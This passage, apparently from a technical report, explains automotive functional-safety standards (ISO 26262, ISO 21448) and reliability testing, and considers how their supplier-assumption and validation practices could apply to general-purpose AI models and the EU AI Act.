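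Even an ASIL D rating covers only malfunctions. NHTSA excluded lane-detection errors caused by poor light when the electronics were working. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers need separate validation targets for such errors.

### Splitting a requirement between two components

Meeting ASIL D in one complex component is expensive, and ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide the requirement between two components through ASIL decomposition. They may replace one ASIL D requirement with two at ASIL B, with one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A, or with one at ASIL D and one that needs only quality management. Each component must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

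For example, one computer might calculate the steering command while another, with its own sensor, blocks any command that would take the car over the lane marking. Either one could prevent the car from leaving its lane. But if both use the same camera, dirt on the lens can make both fail, and the engineers cannot justify the lower grades.

Independence is also hard to achieve inside a computer. Programs of different grades may run on the same machine only if engineers protect each program's memory, guarantee its processing time and secure its communication with other machines. Otherwise, Schildbach explains, all the software on the machine must meet the highest grade of any program on it. Automated cars tend to have one central computer, which makes this separation difficult.

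Schildbach concludes that redundancy does not reliably protect against software faults, citing research showing that versions of the same program from independent teams are likely to contain the same errors. Learned components trained on similar data may well share errors too. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If each detector misses a tenth of the people the other misses, perhaps because the training data for both included few wheelchair users, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. Engineers who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk of a joint miss by a factor of 100.

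### How much testing a target needs

Anyone who doubts these indirect methods might prefer to test the finished system until it has proved itself. The amount of testing follows from a short calculation. If a function fails with probability p on each demand, and the tests are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject a failure probability of p or worse with 95% confidence, the tester needs n large enough that such a run would happen by luck at most 5% of the time:

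(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For the tank's shutdown function, p is 5 × 10⁻³ and the tester needs about 600 demands without a failure. At one real demand per decade, that would take 6,000 years, but an integrator can simulate a few hundred pressure rises on a test bench. The simulated demands must resemble the real ones, including slow rises, sudden rises and any others the plant produces. If one test fails and the tester attributes the failure to chance, the total needed rises to about 950. If the engineers find and correct a fault, the count starts again because they have a new version.

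Under the same rule, a frequency of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would accumulate that much in about eight years, so a manufacturer can sometimes gather the evidence for a mass-produced part that stays the same. But the manufacturer needs the evidence before the first car goes on sale, and will rarely have it by then.

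Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that, if an assessor has no other evidence, a system that has run for a given time without failure has only about an even chance of running that long again. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that running several versions of a program in parallel would not help show that it meets the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. Engineers cannot simply assume that the versions fail independently, and demonstrating independence at such low rates would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

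Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the calculation to automated cars. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would require nearly 100 deaths. Driverless fleets have since driven distances comparable to the lower figure, but their software changed along the way. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that only tests of the same software version support a claim about that version's reliability. Schildbach also rejects purely statistical testing for this reason.

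### What prior evidence can add

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that a 95% confidence level of this kind means that a system worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting its target. Most people want to know that second probability, but calculating it requires a Bayesian method, which starts from a distribution of the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate before testing. Few assessors could honestly specify the whole distribution, and when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on what they assume.

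Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the function fails in no more than one in 10,000 demands. The method then considers every distribution consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. For the tank, the worst case puts 90% of the belief at exactly one failure in 10,000 demands and the other 10% just above the target of 5 × 10⁻³, where successful tests do least to rule it out. After n successes, the assessor's confidence that the function meets its target is then at least

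0.9(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ ÷ [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 5 × 10⁻³)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% after about 150 tests instead of 600. Good prior evidence has saved three-quarters of the work.

For the most demanding targets, a similar proportional saving still leaves an impractical amount of testing. If the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the assessor begins with 90% confidence that the true rate is ten times lower, the system still has to run for about 830 million hours, or some 95,000 years, without a failure. More prior confidence would reduce this further, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that relatively high initial confidence could make the testing of an automated vehicle feasible. But the argument would then depend mostly on the source of that confidence, and a learned component has less of a track record to draw on than conventional software.

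Earlier versions of the method covered only tests with no failures, which suits a nuclear protection system but not a car that has occasional minor crashes. The 2019 paper and its successor, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), allow for infrequent failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. Independence is unrealistic for driving because a car that misreads one stretch of wet road will probably misread the next.

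### What a target needs from a learned component or a general-purpose model

All these calculations require someone to name a hazard, estimate how often it will require action, and draw tests from the conditions in which the system will work. The plant owner can do all three for the tank.

A manufacturer that uses a learned component to detect pedestrians knows the hazard, a collision, and can estimate roughly from recorded traffic how often people step in front of cars. A representative test sample is much harder to obtain. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 on average may miss nearly everyone in an unusual costume or posture, so the average is a poor guide to its performance on a street on carnival day. Its failures may also cluster in conditions that the engineers didn't think to record. Researchers now study how closely test data must match real operation, as in *The Impact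 of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). Hardware is easier to assess. IEC's draft third edition allows a SIL for the hardware that runs any class of AI software, since a chip wears out in the same way whatever it computes.

The developer of a general-purpose AI model lacks all three inputs. One customer may use the model to draft invitations and another to check drug doses, so there is no single hazard from which to derive a tolerable failure rate. The demand rate depends on customers the developer may never meet. The mix of requests changes as people find new uses, and some users deliberately search for requests that make the model fail, which has no equivalent in a physical hazard such as tank pressure. A user who finds a harmful request that works can repeat it and share it. A failure rate measured on ordinary users would therefore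 be a poor guide to this risk. Developers have instead tended to set thresholds for what a model can do.

An organization that puts the model to one fixed use can supply some of the information needed to set a target. A hospital that uses it to check prescriptions can identify the hazard as a dangerous dose that goes unnoticed. Its records show roughly how often doctors prescribe dangerous doses, and it can test the model on past prescriptions. The hospital could then set a target and perhaps show that it is met, as long as the target is modest and pharmacists keep checking prescriptions too. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the hospital has to collect this evidence again.

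## How duties pass between companies in ISO 26262

Carmakers buy many parts from other companies. For a driver assistance system, a carmaker may buy the camera, the radar, the brake computer and the engine computer from four different suppliers. Even if every supplier works carefully, the car can still be dangerous. For example, the camera supplier may expect the brake computer to reject implausible commands, while the brake supplier expects the camera never to send any. IEC 61508 has no specific requirements for managing development across several organisations, as ISO (2018) points out, so ISO added some when it adapted the standard for cars.

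AI products also pass through several companies. One trains a base model, another adapts it to a task, and a third puts it to use. ISO 26262's rules for suppliers therefore look like one of the more promising parts of the standard to borrow, provided each company can tell the next what its product needs to be safe.

### Dividing the work

Work on a new function begins with the item definition. An item is a system, or a group of systems, that performs a vehicle-level function, such as keeping the car in its lane. The definition describes what the item does, its interfaces, its operating conditions, the legal requirements and any known hazards. The standard also requires engineers to set the item's boundary and record their assumptions about everything outside it. Engineers then use a hazard analysis to set safety goals, derive more detailed requirements from those goals, and allocate the requirements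 to parts of the item. If a supplier makes one of those parts, it receives the part's requirements with the order, including the ASIL that each requirement inherits from its safety goal.

Each company has a safety manager who plans, coordinates and tracks the safety work. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works for driver assistance systems at Ford. The safety manager maintains a safety plan that names who will create, support, review or approve each document.

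The companies divide the work in a development interface agreement. According to slides from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, the agreement names both safety managers, the activities each side will carry out, the departments or people responsible, the documents the companies will exchange, and the safety targets. Companies often set this out as a grid, with letters showing who does, approves and supports each activity, and who must be consulted or informed. In the row for the camera's failure analysis, for instance, the supplier's hardware engineer might do the work and the supplier's safety manager approve it. The carmaker would support the analysis by providing the temperature range behind the windscreen, and would receive the list of ways the camera can fail.

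The agreement also sets when each document is due and how closely the carmaker will review it. Frese and colleagues mention that some documents never leave the supplier, and the carmaker's reviewers can read them only on site. This lets the supplier protect its trade secrets while still allowing the carmaker to check its work.

ISO 26262, formally titled *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), applies its rules for passing duties between companies at every level of the supply chain, including subcontractors of subcontractors. Before choosing a supplier, the customer must evaluate its ability to do work of similar complexity and automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The customer and supplier must then comply with the standard jointly. The standard is voluntary, but most contracts for car electronics require compliance, according to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German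 electronics industry association, so a supplier that ignores the standard is usually in breach of contract.

A written agreement can still leave gaps. Frese and colleagues found that people at Ford and its suppliers knew some essential information that they had not written down, such as which document had to be finished before someone else could start another. They proposed a shared list of documents, a map of these dependencies and a sheet for tracking progress. They report successful pilot projects but give no figures on errors or delays.

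### Checking the work

ISO 26262 has two layers of checking. Verification compares each piece of work with its requirements, as in IEC 61508. Confirmation measures check whether the company has achieved functional safety and followed the standard. They consist of reviews of key documents, audits of processes and an overall functional safety assessment. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), ISO's guidance on the first edition, illustrates the difference with a requirement that engineers have split between two components. Verification compares the resulting design with the safety concept. Confirmation includes checking that somebody analysed whether the two components could fail together.

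The standard has three grades of independence for confirmation measures. The lowest requires a reviewer other than the author. The middle grade requires a reviewer from a different team who reports to a different immediate superior. The highest requires a reviewer from a different department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority over the product's release. A functional safety assessment requires the middle grade at ASIL C and the highest at ASIL D. The standard only recommends an assessment at ASIL B, and makes no recommendation for or against one at ASIL A. The review of the hazard analysis, however, requires the highest grade at every ASIL. This is sensible because an analyst who rates a hazard too low also reduces the scrutiny that all later work receives.

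Companies can't avoid this scrutiny by splitting a requirement. The standard's vocabulary specifies that if engineers replace one ASIL D requirement with two at ASIL B, the confirmation measures stay at the level of the original safety goal.

An assessment at a supplier has a limited scope, because ISO holds that only an assessment of the complete item can establish whether it is safe. The vehicle maker appoints assessors for the complete item, who may rely partly on the suppliers' reports and who recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. If a supplier is responsible for the whole item, including its integration into the vehicle, that supplier takes over the vehicle maker's role. The final assessors are therefore responsible for noticing gaps between suppliers, such as a check that the camera supplier and the brake supplier have each left to the other.

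*Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a paper from MISRA, an industry consortium that publishes guidelines for safety-related software, considers everything that a self-driving car depends on, including road maintenance, signs, and weather and traffic information. Many organisations provide these services, and each makes assumptions about the others. MISRA says that no single organisation is responsible for checking these assumptions, and that nobody knows how far they hold in practice. It doubts that contracts between all these organisations would be worth the effort, and recommends that each one at least document its significant assumptions. The car industry therefore does not offer AI companies a model for coordinating a whole society's use of a technology.

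### A part designed before its vehicle

The development interface agreement works when a customer orders a part for a particular car. But a chip maker may design a microcontroller years before anyone decides which cars will use it, and sell it for steering, brakes and airbags. ISO 26262 allows the supplier to develop it as a safety element out of context, which is a safety-related part not developed for a specific item. Intertek, a testing and certification company, says in *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) that this lets suppliers reuse a part across vehicle platforms and speeds up certification. It adds that people often misunderstand the arrangement, particularly when they try to apply it outside the car industry.

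The supplier of a microcontroller starts by imagining a plausible use. It might assume that the chip will calculate steering commands, that a wrong command could be fatal, and that the chip must therefore meet requirements at ASIL D. Next, it decides which faults the chip will handle and which it will leave to the rest of the car. For example, it may build in a circuit that corrects memory errors but assume that a separate device will monitor the supply voltage. The supplier then designs and tests the chip against the assumed requirements and calculates how often the chip would fail dangerously if all the assumptions held.

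The supplier lists these assumptions in a safety manual. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from one such manual, defines assumptions of use as those about the conditions in which customers will use the component, and makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all of them. The integrator works out its own requirements from the real vehicle and compares them line by line with the assumed ones. There is a mismatch if, for example, the manual assumes a safe state in which the steering motor switches off, but the new car has no driver and must keep steering.

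A mismatch does not necessarily rule out the chip. Microchip lets integrators show that another measure is about as effective as the assumed one, or that the assumption is irrelevant because they don't use that part of the chip. Failing that, they must estimate how much the deviation raises the failure rate. If they do none of these, the supplier's failure analysis is no longer valid for their system.

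Suppose the integrator can allow the microcontroller 3 dangerous failures per billion hours, out of the 10 that ASIL D permits for random hardware failures. The supplier has found that voltage faults would corrupt the chip's output 20 times per billion hours, and that other faults would do so once. It has assumed an external monitor that catches 95% of the voltage faults, which leaves

20 × 0.05 + 1 = 2 failures per billion hours.

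The integrator's circuit board has no such monitor. Without one, the rate would be 21, seven times the allowance. But the board's power supply has its own protective circuit, which catches 90% of voltage faults and reduces the rate to 20 × 0.1 + 1 = 3. The integrator can use the chip as long as it documents this argument and nobody later replaces the power supply with a cheaper one that lacks this circuit.

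This arrangement leaves most of the remaining work to the integrator. Texas Instruments (2022) does not sign development interface agreements for such chips, saying that it shares no development work with the customer. This is consistent with the standard, which exempts such off-the-shelf parts from the rules on agreements but requires their assumptions to be validated in the actual vehicle. Microchip's *System-level Software Safety Requirements* lists software that the integrator's system needs and warns that some of it may not be available from Microchip. Design & Reuse's *Fundamentals of Semiconductor ISO 26262 Certification* explains that outside certification helps with the analysis, but that integrators must still examine the product in the context of their own use.

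It seems fair to leave the integrator to check the chip maker's assumptions, since the chip maker cannot inspect a car that does not exist yet. But the integrator can check them only because they are specific. For example, an engineer can measure a voltage or look up whether the software runs a memory test every time the car starts.

A camera module with a learned pedestrian detector is harder to hand over in this way. The supplier can state how high to mount the camera and how clean the windscreen must be. It may also need to assume that the streets look like those in its training images, which an integrator cannot measure with an instrument. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) cites work that identified 1,470 separate hazards for computer vision, and the integrator would need to know which of them the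 supplier's test images cover. The paper proposes recording such information in the documents that ISO 26262 already requires, and argues that development of a learned component should begin with the item rather than the software. If this is right, a supplier that trains a detector before it knows the vehicle has skipped a step that matters more for learned components than for chips.

### Assumptions an AI developer could hand over

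Suppose a software company adapts a general-purpose language model to sort emergency calls by urgency, and an ambulance service uses the result. The model's developer resembles the chip maker, because it trained the model without knowing it would be used for emergency calls. The software company is the integrator. It can send text to the model and read the answers, but it has no access to the training data or the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The table lists statements that a safety manual for the model might contain.

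| Statement | Can the model developer make it? | Can the software company verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts are in a supported language and below a maximum length | Yes | Yes, from call records |
| A dispatcher reviews every call that the model rates as not urgent | Yes, as a condition of use | Only with the ambulance service's help |
| The model misses no more than a stated share of urgent calls | Only for calls like those in its own tests | Yes, on a sample of the service's calls |
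| The test calls were absent from the training data | Yes, if it kept good records | No, but it can test with new calls |
| The model has no hidden trigger that changes its behaviour | No, it can only report what it checked | No |
| The model will stay the same until a stated date | Yes, if it controls the hosting | Partly, by repeating its tests |

The first two statements are conditions that the model's users must meet, like the requirement for a voltage monitor on the circuit board. Conditions of this kind transfer to AI fairly well. The other statements are claims about the model itself. Chip integrators also take many such claims on trust, but they can usually rely on a failure analysis of known parts and years of experience with similar chips. The software company has to depend more on its own tests, which provide little evidence about unusual calls missing from its sample.

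The developer also cannot promise that the model is suitable for sorting emergency calls if the developer has never studied such calls. It can only say that the use is untested, or forbid it. A long list of forbidden uses protects the developer but does little to help the software company, because it does not explain what conditions a use would have to meet to be safe.

On-site review could close part of this gap. If a carmaker's reviewers can read confidential documents at a supplier's premises, a software company or an independent assessor could do the same with training records at an AI developer. A developer with thousands of customers could not host them all, so one assessor would have to review the records and report on behalf of many customers. That report would still cover only the model, so the software company would have to assess the complete call-sorting system, as a carmaker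 does with a complete item.

### When the developer replaces the model remotely

A microcontroller soldered into a steering system stays the same when its maker designs a better one, but the developer of a hosted model can replace the model for every customer overnight. A software company that builds on the model may then be selling a system it has never tested.

By the rule of three from the discussion of testing, the company needs about 3,000 urgent calls without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than one in 1,000. If the ambulance service receives 50 urgent calls a day, collecting them takes 60 days. If the developer updated the model every month, the count would restart before it was complete. Recorded calls help a great deal because the company can run them through a new version in a few hours. They become less informative if the company keeps adjusting its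 instructions to the model until it handles those particular calls correctly.

In a usable safety manual for a hosted model, the developer would have to promise to keep old versions available for a stated time and to announce changes in advance. The software company would then choose when to switch, repeat its tests, and check whether the new version comes with different assumptions. It may also have to repeat any extra training it gave the old version. If the developer reserves the right to change the model without notice, the software company can at best detect the change afterwards.

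### How responsibility gets lost

Interviews with engineers suggest that AI companies often lack even an informal equivalent of the development interface agreement. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open source projects and universities. Under responsible AI guidelines, these engineers were supposed to consider what harm their systems might do. Many felt that this was beyond their power, ability or responsibility, and assumed that some of the work belonged to the person before or after them in the supply chain. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand all of it. A study of 27 people cannot show how common this attitude is, but these engineers made the same mistake as the camera and brake suppliers.

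Modularity also makes the safety element out of context possible, so modularity can hardly be the whole problem. A chip designer may ignore the rest of the car because, under the safety manual, someone else must consider it. The engineers in these interviews had no such document and no named person they could pass a concern to.

Companies may also be unable to find out who that person is. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), a legal and technical analysis rather than a field study, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue that each company sees only a few steps along the chain. They call this limit the "accountability horizon". Agreements at each level of the car industry's supply chain are meant to deal with this problem, because every customer knows its own supplier and can pass requirements down.

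Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that even good information about each component may not be enough. They describe a hypothetical mental health chatbot for a company's employees. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic response based on a crisis plan. The employee ends up with a formal report on file after expressing a moment of stress. Each component may have done roughly what its maker intended. Neumann and Singh conclude that auditors should examine how components affect each other, as well as testing models alone or finished applications as closed boxes. Publishing a model's weights would not solve this, because the surrounding components could remain hidden.

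ISO 26262 already addresses part of this argument by requiring an assessment of the complete item. But a car's components are fixed when the assessor examines them. Neumann and Singh expect AI agents to choose tools and outside services while they work, so the supply chain may differ from one request to the next. An integrator cannot check the safety manual of a component that the agent has yet to select, but the integrator can restrict the agent to a list of components already checked, though this removes some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

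### The European Union's division of duties

The EU's AI Act divides duties similarly to ISO 26262, though it leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. In the example, the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the software company is the provider of the call-sorting system, and the ambulance service is the deployer. The Act classes systems that set priorities for emergency calls as high-risk, so the software company has the heaviest duties, including risk management, testing and technical documentation.

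Article 53 of the EU AI Act contains the counterpart of the safety manual. It requires a model developer to give companies that want to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. At a minimum, this covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, input and output formats, the technical means needed for integration, and information about the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model falls under the Act's extra rules on systemic risk. The list includes neither failure rates nor the conditions an integrator must meet for those rates to hold. A developer could therefore supply everything on the list without giving the software company the equivalent of the chip maker's assumption about a voltage monitor.

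Article 25 comes closer to the development interface agreement. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A model developer therefore could not refuse an agreement as Texas Instruments does. But the Act does not require the companies to assign each safety activity to a named person. It also protects trade secrets, so the companies will have to negotiate how much access is necessary, and a small software company probably has little bargaining power against one of the few developers of leading models.

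Article 25 also determines when the duties move to another company. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another AI system in a way that makes it high-risk. If the ambulance service used an ordinary chatbot to rank calls, it would take on all the duties of a provider. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. This exception gives providers a reason to prohibit risky uses instead of explaining how to make them safer. Under ISO 26262, an integrator that departs from an assumption at least receives the supplier's analysis and can work out what the departure changes.

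The rule for companies that modify a general-purpose model is cruder. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, such a company generally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. The threshold is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but a change that uses little computing power can still affect safety. The software company might use a tiny fraction of the original computing power to make the model's answers shorter, and accidentally teach it to leave out a question about chest pain. ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse how a change affects safety, however little work the change took. The Act covers this case only because the software company is also responsible for the high-risk system as a whole.

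Deployers, such as the ambulance service, have lighter duties. The service must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. This is more than ISO 26262 expects of drivers, who take on part of the risk reduction without being told. The service still depends on the software company to pass on conditions, such as the dispatcher's review of non-urgent calls, in instructions that staff in a busy control room can follow.

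The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as sorting emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. The model developer therefore already has to supply its documentation, but until December 2027 the Act does not require the software company to use it in a risk assessment of the finished system.

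## How ISO 21448 deals with hazards that occur without any fault

Under ISO 26262, a camera supplier has done its job if the camera meets the requirements that came with the order. The car can still hit a pedestrian, perhaps because nobody wrote a requirement to detect a person crouching beside a parked van, or because no affordable camera could have detected that person. ISO 26262 covers neither case because it assumes the intended function is safe, so manufacturers also need ISO 21448.

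ISO 21448 has gained some legal weight. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in the standard (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*). German rules for self-driving vehicles accept compliance with ISO 21448 as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

### Insufficiencies, triggers and misuse

An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in the written requirements. If the specification omits an uncommon road sign, the car has no proper response to it. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the equipment can do, such as a camera's range or a computer's speed. These weaknesses do no harm until a specific condition in the traffic situation, called a triggering condition, sets off a dangerous reaction. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road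 sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the performance insufficiency is the software's limited accuracy.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the manufacturer did not intend but could expect. Under ISO 21448, misuse is direct if it can cause the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a highway system in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the behaviour harder to control or the injuries worse, as when a driver falls asleep while supervising an assistance system. With a camera that watches the driver, a crash happens only if the car steers wrongly and the camera misses the closed eyes. The standard treats the camera's miss as an insufficiency of the car, so the manufacturer has to plan for sleepy drivers and cannot simply tell them to stay awake. This is more realistic than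 the controllability rating in ISO 26262, which assumes an average driver who is fit to drive.

### Automatic braking in low sun

Suppose a manufacturer is developing automatic emergency braking that relies on a single camera. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise the activities that ISO 21448 requires in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, and low sun could matter in all of these activities.

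The designers first describe the function, the known limits of its sensors and its operational design domain. They might specify that the car brakes for vehicles and pedestrians at up to 80 km/h, day or night, on any paved road.

Analysts then ask how the braking could be dangerous. The car could fail to stop for a pedestrian, or it could brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind. The analysts may set a hazard aside only if people can generally control it or it causes no harm. Neither exception applies here, so for each hazard they set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they consider reasonable. They do not assign an ASIL or consider exposure at this stage. Putze and colleagues think this could be a step backwards from ISO 26262 and object that ISO gives no general reason for it.

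Engineers next search for weaknesses and triggering conditions. For example, the software may classify the reflection of low sun off a wet road as a stopped car, or the sun's glare may hide a pedestrian. To confirm a suspected trigger, engineers can simulate the same drive with and without it, then vary its strength to find out when it starts to have an effect. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes software that does this.

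If low sun causes too many errors, the designers modify the function. They could add a radar and let the car brake only when the radar also detects an obstacle, or switch automatic braking off when the sun is straight ahead and warn the driver. Every modification changes the specification, so the process starts again in case the change has created a new hazard. For example, waiting for the radar would prevent braking for reflections, but pedestrians reflect radar weakly, so the car might brake too late for a real person.

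Once the design looks acceptable, testers verify it against the known scenarios. They test the camera, decision software and brakes separately, then the whole car, for example with a dummy pedestrian on a track at sunset. To validate the car against unknown scenarios, they drive long distances on public roads or run simulations with randomly varied conditions, looking for dangers that nobody listed. They might discover that the car also brakes when low sun flickers through a row of trees. Reviewers then weigh all the evidence and recommend for or against release.

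Before releasing the first car, the manufacturer must define a process for monitoring cars in use. Recorders in the cars can capture emergency reactions and moments when drivers unexpectedly take over. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that such data can come only from customers' cars. If the recordings reveal a new trigger, or if traffic rules change, the manufacturer may have to reconsider the risk.

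In this process, the designer decides what the car should do, the tester looks for cases where it does something dangerous, and the fleet monitor reports the cases the tester missed. The driver must supervise the car at Level 2 and be ready to take over at Level 3, while from Level 4 up the system must manage without the driver. If the manufacturer switches off automatic braking in low sun, drivers have to do all the braking themselves when the sun is dazzling them too.

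### The four areas

ISO sorts every relevant scenario into one of four areas, according to whether the manufacturer knows about it and whether it causes hazardous behaviour.

| Area | Example | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | The car stops for a pedestrian in low sun on a dry road | Grows as designers remove hazards and testers confirm the result |
| Known, hazardous | The car brakes for a reflection on a wet road | Shrinks through modification, and testers evaluate the risk that remains |
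| Unknown, hazardous | The car would brake for flickering light between trees, but nobody has noticed | Shrinks as validation and fleet monitoring turn unknown scenarios into known ones |
| Unknown, not hazardous | The car would cope with low sun on fresh snow, but nobody has tried it | Shrinks as a by-product of testing |

Finding a hazard therefore enlarges the known hazardous area until the designers deal with it. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A reflection that appears on every wet winter morning may cause more crashes than a thousand rarer scenarios combined. So a manufacturer could shrink the hazardous areas considerably by fixing rare problems while barely making the car safer.

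### From an accident rate to a test distance

The acceptance criterion can be a description or a number. A manufacturer might argue that the new system is at least as safe as existing ones, or that it prevents more harm than it causes. But an overall reduction in harm can still leave some road users worse off. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the hypothetical example of a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. ISO 21448 partly addresses this problem by also requiring that no known scenario creates an unreasonable risk for specific road users.

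An annex to the standard works out a criterion for unintended braking, which must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose the vehicles in a country travel 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 such collisions, or one every 2 million km. A cautious manufacturer might double that distance and accept one collision every 4 million km.

The validation target is the test result that would show that the car meets this criterion. If the manufacturer treats every unintended braking as a collision, the zero-failure rule from the earlier discussion of testing gives a target of about 12 million km without a single one, for 95% confidence. This is stricter than necessary, because the driver behind usually manages to stop. Suppose that another car is following closely in one case out of five, and that its driver then fails to stop one time in ten. The tolerable rate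 of unintended braking is

(1 ÷ 4,000,000) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1) = 1 ÷ 80,000 per km,

and the test distance falls to about 240,000 km. ISO's formula has a further factor for severity, which is 1 here because every collision counts.

Most of the reduction comes from the two fractions, which ISO's example takes as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that these fractions may depend on the car. If the data came from an older system that braked more gently, the new car might cause a collision in one case in ten instead of one in 50, and the target would be 1.2 million km. They also criticise the formula for covering only one kind of dangerous behaviour. A car that brakes too late, and therefore too hard, for a real obstacle can cause the same collision, so the manufacturer has to add the risks together.

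ISO does not require manufacturers to calculate any of this. Putze and colleagues found that a manufacturer may evaluate all the risks qualitatively, even though most of ISO's examples of acceptance criteria imply numbers. Some judgement is unavoidable either way. *When and How Severely* (2026) applies the standard to large learned models that drive a car from camera images. A single limit on sensor noise for all conditions proved too strict in four of six traffic scenarios, so the paper sets a limit for each scenario and adds a cap on the rate of severe failures. It leaves open how to derive that cap from the risk society will accept.

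### Hazards that nobody has listed

ISO 21448 requires evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios also meets the acceptance criteria, and critics consider this the weakest part of the standard. Burton and McDermid (2023) object in *Closing the gaps* that the standard gives no guidance for judging whether few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) write in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that the standard lists factors to consider but gives no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions.

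Koopman and Widen doubt that manufacturers can find enough hazards before release if there are very many and each is very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 different hazards and a car meets each one, on average, once in 100 million km. Together they occur about once every 10,000 km. A test fleet that drives 10 million km will discover about 950 of them. If the designers fix all of those, the remaining hazards still occur about once every 11,000 km, so the car is only about 10% safer.

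One response is to measure scenario coverage instead of distance. Testers list the types of situation in the operational design domain, including foreseeable misuse, and test examples of each. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) uses the standard to derive a requirement that generated scenarios model the whole domain. However, Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for sufficient coverage, and they think it is probably impossible to describe every influence that may occur on a real road. For example, a team that never thought of light flickering between trees could test its entire list and still miss the problem.

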